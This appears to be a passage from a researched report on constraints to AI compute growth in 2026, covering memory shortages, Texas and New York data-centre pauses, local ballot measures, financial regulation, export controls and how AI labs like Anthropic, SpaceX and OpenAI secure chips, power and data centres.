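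Higher memory costs have affected cheap phones the most. Memory made up about 10% of the component cost of a low-end phone in early 2025. Counterpoint Research later put it at 43% for phones under $200. It expected their retail prices to rise by about $30, and those of some expensive models by $150–200. Manufacturers can limit the effect by using cheaper parts elsewhere or making fewer low-end models. Apple and Samsung can absorb higher costs more easily than companies that sell mostly cheap phones.

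Phone sales have fallen much further than analysts expected. In January, the research firm Counterpoint predicted phone shipments would drop 2.1% in 2026. Gartner, another research firm, later forecast a drop of 8.4%. By November, Wang put the fall in phone processor shipments at nearly 20%. Processor shipments may fall more than phone sales, since phone makers can use up processors they already have in stock, but the decline is clearly severe.

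Gartner expected computer shipments to fall by 10.4%, computer prices to rise by 17%, and consumers to keep their computers 20% longer. Lenovo has stockpiled memory, and Sony was considering delaying its next PlayStation to 2028 or 2029. Elon Musk said Tesla would have to build its own memory plant.

### When a higher price helps

A higher price can relieve a shortage within a year if someone else is willing to give up the product, or if suppliers can increase output without building a new plant. AI companies have obtained memory at the expense of phone and computer makers. TSMC has converted machines from an older generation of chips to a newer one and gotten more wafers out of its existing fabs.

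| Shortage | What a higher price can do within a year | What takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced processors | Move wafers from other products to AI; convert older machines | New fabs |
| Memory | Move production from phones and computers to servers | New memory plants |
| Data-centre buildings | Pay crews to work faster; take over another company's site | Campuses of a gigawatt or more |
| Power | Buy another project's place in the queue; use sites with spare grid capacity | Large turbines and new power lines |

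Switching chip production from phones to AI can help only once, and much of the switch has already happened. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned 55% of its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI, and 32% from smartphones. By the third quarter of 2026, the shares were 68% and 21%, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). If TSMC could use all its smartphone capacity for high-performance computing instead, its revenue from high-performance computing would rise by about 31%. If AI companies' compute grew 2.2-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's, they would use up that gain in about four months.

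## How can governments and voters slow the build-out?

State and local governments can slow the build-out most directly, because every data centre needs a site and electricity. In 2026 New York stopped issuing permits for large new data centres, Texas paused their grid connections, and voters in dozens of towns approved limits. These measures show little sign so far of having reduced total compute. Many of the rules exempt projects that already have permits, and a builder can often move to another state or generate its own power. Central banks and financial supervisors could affect the whole industry at once, but they have mostly issued warnings.

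| What the measure acts on | Examples | How it reduces compute | How a builder can get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites and power | Moratoria, size limits, pauses in grid connections | Data centres open later or not at all | Move to another town or state, stay below the size limit, generate power on site |
| Running and equipment costs | Higher electricity tariffs, an end to tax breaks | Some projects stop being profitable | Move somewhere cheaper, or pay |
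| Money | Higher interest rates, limits on bank lending | Weaker builders cannot borrow | Borrow from bond investors, private credit funds or suppliers |
| Chips | Export controls | Companies in the target country get fewer or worse chips | Rent chips abroad, smuggle them, develop domestic ones |
| Models | Limits on training or release | Labs need less R&D compute, or earn less to pay for it | Use the chips to serve customers, train in another country |

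### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered Texas regulators to audit every data centre seeking a connection to the state's main grid, and to finish before any more projects moved forward. The announcement, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026), cites 474 gigawatts of connection requests, more than five times the grid's record demand. A long delay would matter nationally because a quarter of the planned US build-out of AI infrastructure is due to go to Texas, according to a CNN report cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026).

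The grid operator, ERCOT, responded by pausing its Batch Zero study of how much power it could supply to a first group of large projects. It also stopped giving data centres of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. But KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that the pause mostly applied to about 300 projects and left out many others.

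| Type of project | Effect of the August pause |
|---|---|
| 75 megawatts or more, on ERCOT's grid | No study or approval until ERCOT has checked the project |
| 25 to 75 megawatts | A survey to answer, but no pause |
| Under 25 megawatts | None |
| Own power plant and no grid connection | None |
| El Paso and other areas outside ERCOT's grid | ERCOT has no authority there |

The medium-sized projects total about 8.8 gigawatts, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). That is as much power as 44 of the 200-megawatt campuses described earlier.

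Even the large projects may lose little time to the pause in the study. ERCOT had planned to check which projects were ready to build while it studied their power supply. Abbott's order made ERCOT finish the checks first, but in August it still expected to deliver the results of the study by 9 April 2027, as originally planned. Gibson Dunn, a law firm, told its clients that the order was not a moratorium. Beth Garza, who used to monitor the Texas electricity market, doubted that ERCOT would meet the April date, which she thought might have been unrealistic from the start.

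The ban on switching on finished sites could do more damage. On the figures used earlier, a completed 200-megawatt campus costs its owner about $1.69 billion a year in interest and depreciation, whether or not it has power. An owner who waits to buy the chips can cut this to roughly $230 million a year, but still earns nothing from the buildings.

A pause with no end date also makes projects harder to finance. In August, National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised lenders to allow for delays of unknown length. By early December the grid pause had lasted four months. A delay that long can trigger some of the cancellation clauses that worry lenders, unless the contract excuses delays caused by the government.

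On 21 September Abbott added a second pause, on environmental permits. Collins, in *Abbott puts the brakes on data center permits*, reports that this put two planned campuses in a single county in doubt, one of more than 4 gigawatts and another worth about $7.3 billion. The order did not cancel either project, and its effect depended on which permits each developer already had.

The state applied this pause unevenly. After environmental groups noticed that some construction permits were still going through, the permitting agency suspended them and shut down its electronic filing system, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The agency resumed normal permitting on 16 November, before ERCOT had finished the audit. Kern (2026), citing Politico, writes in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*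 that the first new permit appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project.

The pause on grid connections seems to have continued, as National Law Review had found no notice lifting it by 28 November. ERCOT is due to report on the audit by 10 December, and regulators plan to discuss the findings a week later.

The audit might eventually help serious builders, because ERCOT could connect their projects sooner with fewer speculative requests to study. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it provisionally gave its highest status to 204 projects, with 66.4 gigawatts of demand. It excluded 373 projects, with 302.2 gigawatts, from the first study.

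The next governor, Gina Hinojosa, may be much stricter. Hinojosa, a Democrat, defeated Abbott on 3 November after promising to stop all data-centre approvals until the legislature passes laws to protect residents. She takes office on 19 January, the month the legislature returns. Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026) points out that the length of her moratorium would depend on negotiations with lawmakers and the extent of her legal powers.

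If Hinojosa stopped every planned project in Texas and none moved elsewhere, she would hold up about a quarter of the planned US build-out. If half of that capacity was already approved or moved to another state, she would hold up about an eighth. Most of the effect would come in 2028 or later, because projects take time to build and some sites already have permits.

### Moratoria in other states

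New York adopted the first statewide data centre moratorium in July. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium* (2026) reports that it applies to facilities of 50 megawatts or more and lasts up to a year, or until the state finishes writing environmental standards. Developers whose permit applications were already complete can go ahead.

New York's data centre moratorium halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). That is less than 2% of what Goldman Sachs expected companies to invest in AI in the United States in 2026 alone, and builders would have spent the $10 billion over several years. The largest data centres were going to be built elsewhere anyway. The data centre operator Digital Realty told Reuters that the moratorium would probably push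 investment into other states.

Other states have struggled to do the same. Maine's legislature passed a similar measure, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had lost its mill. In July, AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026) counted proposals in at least a dozen states, but most had made little progress.

A single state's moratorium is fairly weak. Even if ten states banned new data centres, builders could go to the other forty, though they might have to accept slower grid connections or more expensive land. A moratorium is much more effective if it covers places with spare power, so one in Texas would matter more than one in New York. A regional electricity shortage would also make every remaining site harder to replace.

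### The November elections

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts differ slightly. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) gives Ballotpedia's figures for the whole year, in which 46 of 47 results went against the industry. The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected extra public hearings for large industrial projects.

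Slade, Stockton and colleagues calculate in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson* that 77% of about 266,000 voters supported restrictions on data centers. They work for More Perfect Union, a group that campaigns against the technology industry, but official-looking tallies from individual towns are similar. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard voted for outright bans, with 76% and 77% in favor.

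Many of the measures were narrower than a full ban. The most common type limited a data centre's power demand, usually to 25 megawatts, an eighth of what the 200-megawatt campus needs. Some lasted as little as 180 days. Kansas voters approved one of the strictest, a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

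These votes directly affect only a small part of the country. The measures drew about 6,000 votes each on average, so most of the places involved are small, and a developer can usually find another town. State law also protects many projects that had already received their approvals. Those projects may even gain. National Law Review expects owners of existing data centres to face less new competition and perhaps charge higher rents. Higher rents would make compute more expensive for AI labs even if no one cancelled a data centre.

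The elections may have more effect through the politicians who won. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Sherrod Brown won a US Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers." FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) also mentions Abdul El-Sayed, an outspoken critic of data centres who won in Michigan. These victories don't measure support for a moratorium, since a voter who dislikes data centres may still choose a candidate mainly because of inflation or the president.

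A national moratorium is unlikely in the next two years. Slade and colleagues identify at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who supported one. Even if Congress had twice that many supporters in total, they would hold less than a fifth of its 535 seats, and President Trump could veto a bill. State legislatures and governors face fewer obstacles.

### Why charging more works differently from refusing permission

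Many politicians want data centres to pay more. Texas already requires large power users to pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, and regulators are considering a standard contract with a minimum electricity bill. Governor Greg Abbott wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York has said she will seek to repeal her state's exemption.

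Such charges would raise money without stopping many projects. If the 200-megawatt campus ran constantly and paid 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $123 million a year. A 50% increase in the tariff would add $61 million, or about 3% of the campus's yearly cost, including interest and depreciation. A sales tax of 6.25%, the Texas state rate, on its $5.6 billion of computing equipment would add $350 million, or about 4%, to the initial cost.

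| Change affecting the 200-megawatt campus | Approximate cost to the owner |
|---|---|
| Electricity tariff rises by half | $61 million a year |
| Sales tax of 6.25% on computing equipment | $350 million at the start |
| Buildings finished, but no power for a year and no chips installed | $230 million, plus a year's lost revenue |
| Whole campus finished, but no power for a year | $1.69 billion, plus a year's lost revenue |

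A profitable lab could pay the first two costs and carry on. A neocloud with fixed-price contracts is less able to absorb them, but a long delay would usually still hurt it more than a higher electricity bill. A government that wants to slow AI would therefore have to restrict connections or permits. If it mainly wants to protect households, it could charge builders more and let them continue.

### What central banks and supervisors have done

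Central banks can slow investment by raising interest rates, as the Federal Reserve did in September to fight inflation. This is a poor way to slow AI in particular, because housing is much more sensitive to interest rates and would suffer first.

Financial supervisors have more selective tools. They can make banks fund more of each risky loan with shareholders' money, which makes the loan less profitable, or they can limit how much a bank lends to one borrower. So far, the main European authorities have asked questions and published warnings instead.

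| Authority | What it did in 2026 | Effect on lending |
|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank (ECB), February | Asked some banks for details of their data-centre loans | At least one bank took this as advice to be careful |
| Bank for International Settlements, June | Warned that opaque AI lending could lead to a financial crisis | No direct effect, since it does not supervise banks |
| ECB, November | Published figures on banks' AI lending and warned of losses | No new limit on bank loans to AI |
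| Bank of England, November | Warned about AI debt, but cut banks' capital requirements | Banks can lend more |

The ECB's questions may still have had some influence, since a banker who expects awkward questions may turn down a loan that the rules allow. The Business Times' *ECB steps up scrutiny of European banks’ AI industry exposure* cites an anonymous source as saying that one bank took the questions as a call for caution.

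But the ECB supervises only a small part of AI finance. Euro-area banks had promised €24.3 billion to companies in the AI supply chain by June, according to UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area*. This is less than a twentieth of what the four largest hyperscalers plan to invest in 2026. Just 1.2–1.3% of the banks' lending to companies goes to data centres, although Canepa and Koranyi report in *Euro zone banks’ data centre exposure small but growing, ECB says* that data centres account for a relatively large share of new loans.

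Limits on banks would also push some of the lending elsewhere, potentially to private credit funds, and banks could insure more of their loans. In a typical deal, insurers take on 20–50% of the risk on a loan, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back*. ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić said in November that authorities still had limited tools to deal with risks outside the banks, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar*. The ECB is considering limits on borrowing by hedge funds and wants investment funds to make sure they can repay investors who leave, but neither step would directly restrict lending to data centres.

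Financial supervisors have a reason to restrict lending slowly. Infostart's *Az AI-boom globális pénzügyi összeomláshoz vezethet* (2026) describes the Bank for International Settlements' fear that a sudden cut in hyperscalers' spending would leave their suppliers unable to repay loans. A supervisor who abruptly stopped new lending could cause the same losses. Gradual limits on new loans would be safer, but would give builders time to find other lenders.

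The Bank of England has even made lending easier. On 26 November it warned that AI companies' finances were becoming more complex and circular, and the same day it set out a further cut in British banks' capital requirements. The cut would free about £100 billion for lending of all kinds, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*. Some of that could go to data centres.

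### Export controls

Export controls mainly change who gets the chips. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the Netherlands does not let ASML sell its most advanced lithography machines there. As long as TSMC has more orders than it can fill, a chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China will usually go to another customer. The world's total compute therefore stays about the same, and American labs may get slightly more of it.

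Export controls on chips sold to China could reduce total compute in the longer run. TSMC builds fabs based on the sales it expects, so losing a large market gives it less reason to expand. China has responded by trying to make its own chips and chipmaking machines, which would take years but would add to world supply if it succeeded. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries unless the rules cover cloud services.

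These controls therefore do little to slow a takeoff led by American labs. They could help indirectly by making Americans more willing to accept other limits, since a common argument against slowing down is that China would catch up.

### Would slower research reduce investment?

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. GlobalCapital's *Dreams of an AI slowdown won't keep the bond market safe* argues that such a slowdown would not reduce capital spending. The three men were worried about losing control of AI, and did not propose to stop selling it. Even if all research stopped, the article argues, more people and businesses would adopt the existing models, and serving them would take more and more chips and power.

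The argument is strong for projects already under contract. A lab with contracts like Anthropic's would still owe its suppliers about as much if it paused training for a few weeks, and it could use the idle chips to serve customers or study the safety of its models.

It is weaker for later orders, because research uses so much of the labs' compute. Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If it stopped all research and used those chips for customers, it could serve about three times as many without buying more chips. If sales kept growing by 47% a quarter, as they did in the third quarter, they would use up this extra capacity in about nine months. At 20% a quarter, it would last a year and a half, and Anthropic is due to receive much more compute during that time.

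Slower progress could also reduce the revenue that pays for new data centres. GlobalCapital expects customers to look for the cheapest model that meets their needs, including Chinese ones. If the leading labs stopped improving their models, cheaper rivals would catch up and prices would fall. Investors would then have less reason to fund the next expansion.

A limit on releasing models would probably reduce investment faster than a limit on training them. A lab that stops training can still sell its latest model, but one that has spent billions of dollars on a model it isn't allowed to release has to pay for the next one with revenue from older products.

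GlobalCapital doubted that any slowdown would happen, because Trump had rejected the idea. Without government rules, each company would have to trust its competitors to slow down too.

### Government support for the build-out

The Trump administration treats data centres as a national priority, according to The Korea Times' *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens* (2026). Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, arguing that regulation would help China. But towns and states control most zoning, and a federal official generally cannot order a town council to approve a building. Federal agencies have more control over the permits they issue and the use of federal land.

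Local governments also have reasons to approve data centers. Kern reports that Abilene, Texas, was promised about $30 million a year from the Stargate campus even after a tax reduction, and the city's sales tax revenue through May was 34% higher than a year earlier. The job gains are less certain. Oracle representatives have said the campus will provide 1,000 long-term jobs, but the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run it at about 100. Abilene's rents have also risen by nearly 50%.

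Subsidies matter most to projects that are barely profitable, and much less to a lab whose customers are already waiting for capacity. A promise of quick permits and a grid connection would help that lab more than a small tax reduction.

A public guarantee of AI companies' debts would be a much larger intervention. It would work like a supplier's backstop, but most lenders trust the US government more than any company. If a guarantee let a neocloud borrow at 5.75% instead of 17.5%, the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, its yearly payments for chips would fall by a quarter. More importantly, the neocloud could still borrow when private lenders had reached their limits.

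Such a guarantee could largely remove a shortage of financial capital, but taxpayers would bear the losses if AI earned less than its builders hoped. It also wouldn't shorten the wait for transformers or make towns more willing to accept data centres. Members of Congress would probably find the guarantee hard to defend after November's elections.

### Would higher bills and scarcer housing provoke more restrictions?

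Higher electricity bills have already helped bring about limits on data centres. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, says in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres when he knocked on their doors. Hochul gave higher bills as one of her reasons for New York's moratorium, and the 25-megawatt limits partly reflect the same concern. Faster building puts more strain on the grid, which increases voters' support for rules that slow it down.

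The effect of AI borrowing on housing is harder for voters to see than a data centre by the road, and economists still disagree about how much it has raised mortgage rates. Mortgage rates rose enough during 2026 to add more to the monthly payment on a new $500,000 loan than many households pay for electricity. But the ballot measures were about power, water, land and local control, not interest rates. Politicians could start linking AI to housing costs if rates stay high, especially in places such as Abilene, where rents have risen too.

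Builders could calm some of this opposition by paying for their own power lines and guaranteeing that household bills won't rise. They could afford this at the prices in the example above. These measures would not satisfy people who object to noise, water use or AI itself. Greater openness might also help, but by 3 December only six of more than 400 Texas projects had agreed to publish their answers to ERCOT's survey, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

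## What do AI companies gain by building their own infrastructure?

AI companies that build their own infrastructure can get compute sooner and avoid paying some of their suppliers' profits. But they have to raise more money at the start, and they still depend on the same few makers of chips, turbines and lithography machines. Designing chips probably saves the most money. A chip factory would save less and might produce little before 2030, so the best reason to build one is to be sure of getting chips.

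### From renting compute to making chips

A company can take over the supply of its compute one step at a time.

| What the company does | What it avoids | What it takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Rents cloud capacity | The wait to build a data centre | The cloud company's profit margin; competition with other customers |
| Leases a dedicated site | Much of the cloud company's margin | Rent for up to 20 years, even if it needs less compute |
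| Owns the data centre | The landlord's profit; delays in agreeing changes with a landlord | The full cost at the start; one or two years of construction, or more |
| Generates its own power | Some or all of the wait for the grid | Generators, air permits and the risk of higher fuel prices |
| Designs its own chips | Part of the chip seller's margin | A design team, new software and several years of work |
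| Makes its own chips | The chipmaker's margin and order queue | Tens of billions of dollars, scarce expertise and three to five years of work |

A company can handle some steps of building its infrastructure itself and leave others to suppliers. Google designs chips and owns data centres but has other companies make the chips. Anthropic has bought generators while leasing its data centres.

Renting gets a company the most compute for a limited amount of cash. In September, the investment research firm 22V Research (2026) put the rent for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips at about $16 million a year per megawatt. A building with power but no chips rented for about $2 million a year per megawatt.

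The 200-megawatt campus described earlier would cost about $41 million per megawatt to build. At 8% interest, its owner would pay about $10 million a year per megawatt for interest, depreciation and electricity. The remaining $6 million of the annual rent per megawatt covers staff, repairs, idle capacity and the cloud company's profit. An AI company that owned its campus could save some of that $6 million, though less than this comparison suggests, because the rented Vera Rubin chips probably cost more than the chips in that campus.

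A lab with $10 billion in cash could rent 625 megawatts of computing capacity for a year or build only 244 megawatts. The owner would still have working chips in the second year, when the renter would have to pay again. A lab that urgently needs to train a better model might still prefer to rent.

Renting also makes a lab dependent on its rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft account for 31% of Anthropic's contractual obligations, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO*. All three invest in Anthropic, buy its models and sell competing AI products. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and use what they learn about its business to compete with it, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

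### Anthropic's dedicated sites

Anthropic has chosen something between renting and owning. Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power, then build and run the data centre. Anthropic leases the chips separately.

Securing data center space separately from chips lets Anthropic reserve the building first, since it takes longer to get, and commit to the more expensive chips later. According to 22V Research, a gigawatt of empty space with power costs about $2 billion a year, compared with $16 billion for a gigawatt of rented compute. If Anthropic overestimates its needs, it therefore wastes much less money on empty buildings than it would on idle chips. It can also fill a site with whichever chips are available, because its models run on chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD.

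Anthropic needs little of its own money for infrastructure because landlords and chip lessors raise most of the money. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

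Working with several developers can also be faster than building alone. Epoch AI notes that a site with a power connection, permits and equipment on order is worth far more than an empty field. The five Fluidstack projects for Anthropic range from 168 to 430 megawatts, and each developer brought a site it already controlled. If Anthropic had insisted on owning everything, it might have had to start waiting for power connections, permits and equipment from scratch at five sites.

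Most of the data centre capacity that AI companies have announced is not yet running. Anthropic's first dedicated data centre opened in 2026. Michael Parekh's *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (2026) puts the company's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, rising to 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. 22V Research added up the announced deals and got more than 30 gigawatts by the end of the decade. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity that a lab has under contract from capacity that has power and permits and is running.

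Anthropic Direct doesn't replace the cloud. Mint's figures imply commitments of about $510 billion for cloud capacity and $300 billion for data-centre and chip partners.

### Power on site

Anthropic has agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators and the engineering work to install them, according to *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026). The seller, OnePWR Solutions, had already ordered the generators from Caterpillar, and they should become available over the next two years.

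Generators cost about $2 million per megawatt, or 5% of the cost of a campus. At the rates used earlier, 1.7 gigawatts of finished data centres sitting idle without power would cost about $14.4 billion a year in interest and depreciation, so the generators would pay for themselves if they supplied power three months sooner.

An owner who hadn't yet bought the chips would lose only about $2 billion for each year of delay, so the generators would have to save 21 months to justify their price, not counting lost revenue. This calculation leaves out fuel. A site also needs spare generators, so 1.7 gigawatts of them can't reliably run 1.7 gigawatts of data centres.

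Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had earlier powered its Colossus data centre in Memphis partly with portable gas turbines while it waited for a larger grid connection, and local residents objected to the pollution. Infobae's *Anthropic admite que depende del gas natural* (2026) explains that other developers are now installing gas engines or simpler turbines because the best turbines are unavailable. These substitutes burn more fuel for the same electricity.

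On-site power gets a lab electricity sooner but exposes it to fuel-price risk. Some of Anthropic's power and data-centre contracts run for 20 years, with annual price increases and no cap on the fuel costs it must pay. Its Broadcom chip leases last five years, so one power contract could span four of them. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a landlord's power contract.

Gas could become scarce too. In its prospectus, Anthropic says it expects more competition for gas and pipeline capacity in the places that allow on-site generation. A lab that builds there to avoid the grid may have to wait for pipeline capacity.

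### How much does a custom chip save?

Nvidia's gross margin has been around 70–75% in recent years. A company that designs its own chip can avoid part of this margin, but it usually needs a partner such as Broadcom to turn the design into a product, and the partner charges a margin too.

Suppose $4 billion of the $5.6 billion spent on computing equipment for the 200-megawatt campus goes to a chip seller with a 75% margin. The chips then cost $1 billion to produce. If custom chips cost the same to produce and the design partner has a 50% margin, the buyer pays $2 billion.

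| | Chips from a seller with a 75% margin | Custom chips from a partner with a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of producing the chips | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Price of the chips | $4.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Rest of the campus | $4.2 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Total for 200 megawatts | $8.2 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Capacity that $100 billion buys | 2.4 gigawatts | 3.2 gigawatts |

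The custom chip costs half as much as the chip it replaces, but the buyer gets only 32% more compute for the same money, because they still have to pay for buildings, networking and power equipment. If the custom chip did 20% less work than the chip it replaced, the gain would fall to 6%, and if it did 24% less, the gain would disappear.

If developing the chip costs $2 billion, a company that built one such campus would just break even, and a company that built ten would save a net $18 billion. Custom chips therefore make the most sense for the largest buyers.

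A company that saves money by using its own chips can spend the savings on more compute only if it can also get more power. When power is scarcer than money, a chip's energy efficiency matters more than its price. For example, a company limited to 2.4 gigawatts could save about $24 billion with its own chips, but it would get more compute only if those chips did more work per watt than the ones they replaced, and less compute if they did less.

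A lab that uses someone else's custom chip gets only the part of the saving that the designer passes on. Anthropic's first Broadcom deal covered slightly more than a gigawatt of Google's chips for $34.5 billion, or almost $35 million per megawatt, compared with $28 million per megawatt for computing equipment at the example campus. The two figures may be based on different definitions of a megawatt, and Google's chips may do more computing per megawatt, but Anthropic doesn't seem to be getting an unusually low price.

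Custom chips are also weaker collateral. According to UA.News, an analyst at the rating agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's chips are harder than Nvidia's to lease to someone else, because fewer companies can use them. This helps explain why lenders wanted Broadcom's backstop.

Designing a chip doesn't guarantee that anyone will make it. Tesla designed the AI5 chip for its cars and robots, but the chip may not ship in large numbers in 2027. TecnoAndroid's *Terafab valuta 100 macchine EUV da ASML* attributes much of the delay to Tesla's design partner, which gave its limited TSMC capacity to more profitable orders from Microsoft and Google.

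### How the companies compare

| Company | Working now | Planned or announced | Main outside suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own data centres and chips | More chips for Anthropic from 2028 | Broadcom, TSMC |
| SpaceX | Colossus and Colossus II | 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027; a chip factory | Nvidia |
| Anthropic | Rented cloud capacity; its first dedicated data centre | More than 15 gigawatts by 2028; 1.7 gigawatts of generators | Google, Amazon, Broadcom, SpaceX |
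| OpenAI | Rented capacity, including at the Abilene campus | 10-gigawatt Stargate project; chips designed with Broadcom | Oracle, Nvidia, Broadcom |

Google is the most integrated of the four. It designs chips, owns data centres, develops AI models and sells computing capacity. If it needs more compute for research, it can take some from its cloud business. It also benefits when its rival Anthropic does well. Mint reports that Google was expected to own about 13% of Anthropic after the IPO. But Google still needs TSMC to make its chips, and it can't build power lines by itself.

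SpaceX owns or controls more of its infrastructure than the other labs do. Musk said in October that he expected the company to have 2.5–3 gigawatts running by the end of 2026 and 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. The first part of the 2027 expansion would be a cluster of 440,000 Nvidia chips, due by the end of June.

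The 2027 target looks very hard to finance. Computing equipment for 10 more gigawatts would cost about $280 billion at the example campus's prices. SpaceX's November financing covered chips worth $47.3 billion, about a sixth of that.

A company that owns its infrastructure can sell computing capacity it doesn't need, while one that only rents usually has much less freedom to do so. SpaceX, for example, said in its May prospectus that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for part of its capacity while SpaceX trained its own Grok 5 model at Colossus II (quoted in Willison 2026). Later deals raise the figure to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Tom's Hardware expected in December.

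But even with its own data centres, SpaceX still depends on its chip suppliers. Tom's Hardware reports that SpaceX said in the prospectus that it had no long-term contracts with them and bought all its AI chips through individual purchase orders. In a shortage, a supplier could sell the next batch to someone else. Anthropic has longer contracts, but it told investors that Broadcom's position as both its supplier and its lessor created "potential conflicts of interest", according to CNA.

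Outsiders can check less about OpenAI, because it filed its IPO documents confidentially. OpenAI announced Stargate, its data-centre venture with Oracle and SoftBank, in January 2025. The partners have since restructured it, and Tom's Hardware reports that it was expected to reach its full 10 gigawatts only in the 2030s. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed chips by the end of 2029. The two plans may overlap, because the chips could go into Stargate's data centres.

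### Terafab

Of the four, only Musk's companies are trying to make their own advanced chips. Tesla and SpaceX plan to build Terafab in Grimes County, Texas, where one complex would make processors and memory, package them together and test them. They intend to use the chips in Tesla's robots and self-driving taxis and in data centres SpaceX wants to put in space, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026).

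The project has become more concrete during the year. Musk announced it in March, and Intel joined in April. Electrek (2026) reported in May that SpaceX's prospectus described the project as being at "very early stages" and that SpaceX had no binding terms with its partners. TechRadar quotes the prospectus's warning that neither Tesla nor Intel had to stay in the project. Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026) reports that the two companies committed to that initial amount in August. Construction began in October.

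That money will cover only a small part of the plan. Earlier planning documents estimated an initial cost of $55 billion, rising to as much as $119 billion after later expansions. Terafab has told ASML it may need up to 100 lithography machines by 2030, according to DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'ın Terafab projesinden 40 milyar dolarlık ASML siparişi*. At about $400 million each, 100 machines alone would cost about $40 billion.

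Lower costs would not justify this investment. In the example above, designing a custom chip saves $2 billion per campus. Even if the company could then make the chips for nothing, it would save only $1 billion more. Part of that $1 billion is the cost of memory, which is unusually expensive now but may not be by the time Terafab can make it.

Terafab makes more sense as protection against a shortage. SpaceX believes it needs far more AI chips than it can currently buy, and TSMC builds less capacity than its customers want. Musk's companies would be willing to build a fab that TSMC considers too risky, because they would use the chips themselves. But if they needed fewer chips than expected, they would be left with an idle fab.

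The announced dates are much earlier than outside estimates. DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk’ın dev çip fabrikası için kritik geri sayım başladı* cites the research firm SemiAnalysis's timetable for a smaller research fab near Austin and an industry estimate for the main fab.

| Milestone | Musk's target | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First test chip, Austin | Second quarter of 2027 | Fab ready to process wafers around early 2028 |
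| Large-scale production, Grimes County | Third or fourth quarter of 2028 | 2030s |

The main fab would take about 20 months to build and 17 months to equip. If work starts in October 2026, the fab would be equipped by late 2029, and getting most of the chips to work would take longer. TSMC's usual lead times also suggest full production between late 2029 and 2031. Musk called his dates highly aspirational.

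The first of ASML's most important machines should arrive in mid-2027, when the quarter in which Musk wants the first test chip will be mostly over. Terafab also plans to use a new manufacturing process, Intel's 14A, which Intel itself hopes to bring into large-scale production in 2028. To meet Musk's target, Terafab would have to match Intel's pace despite being new to chipmaking.

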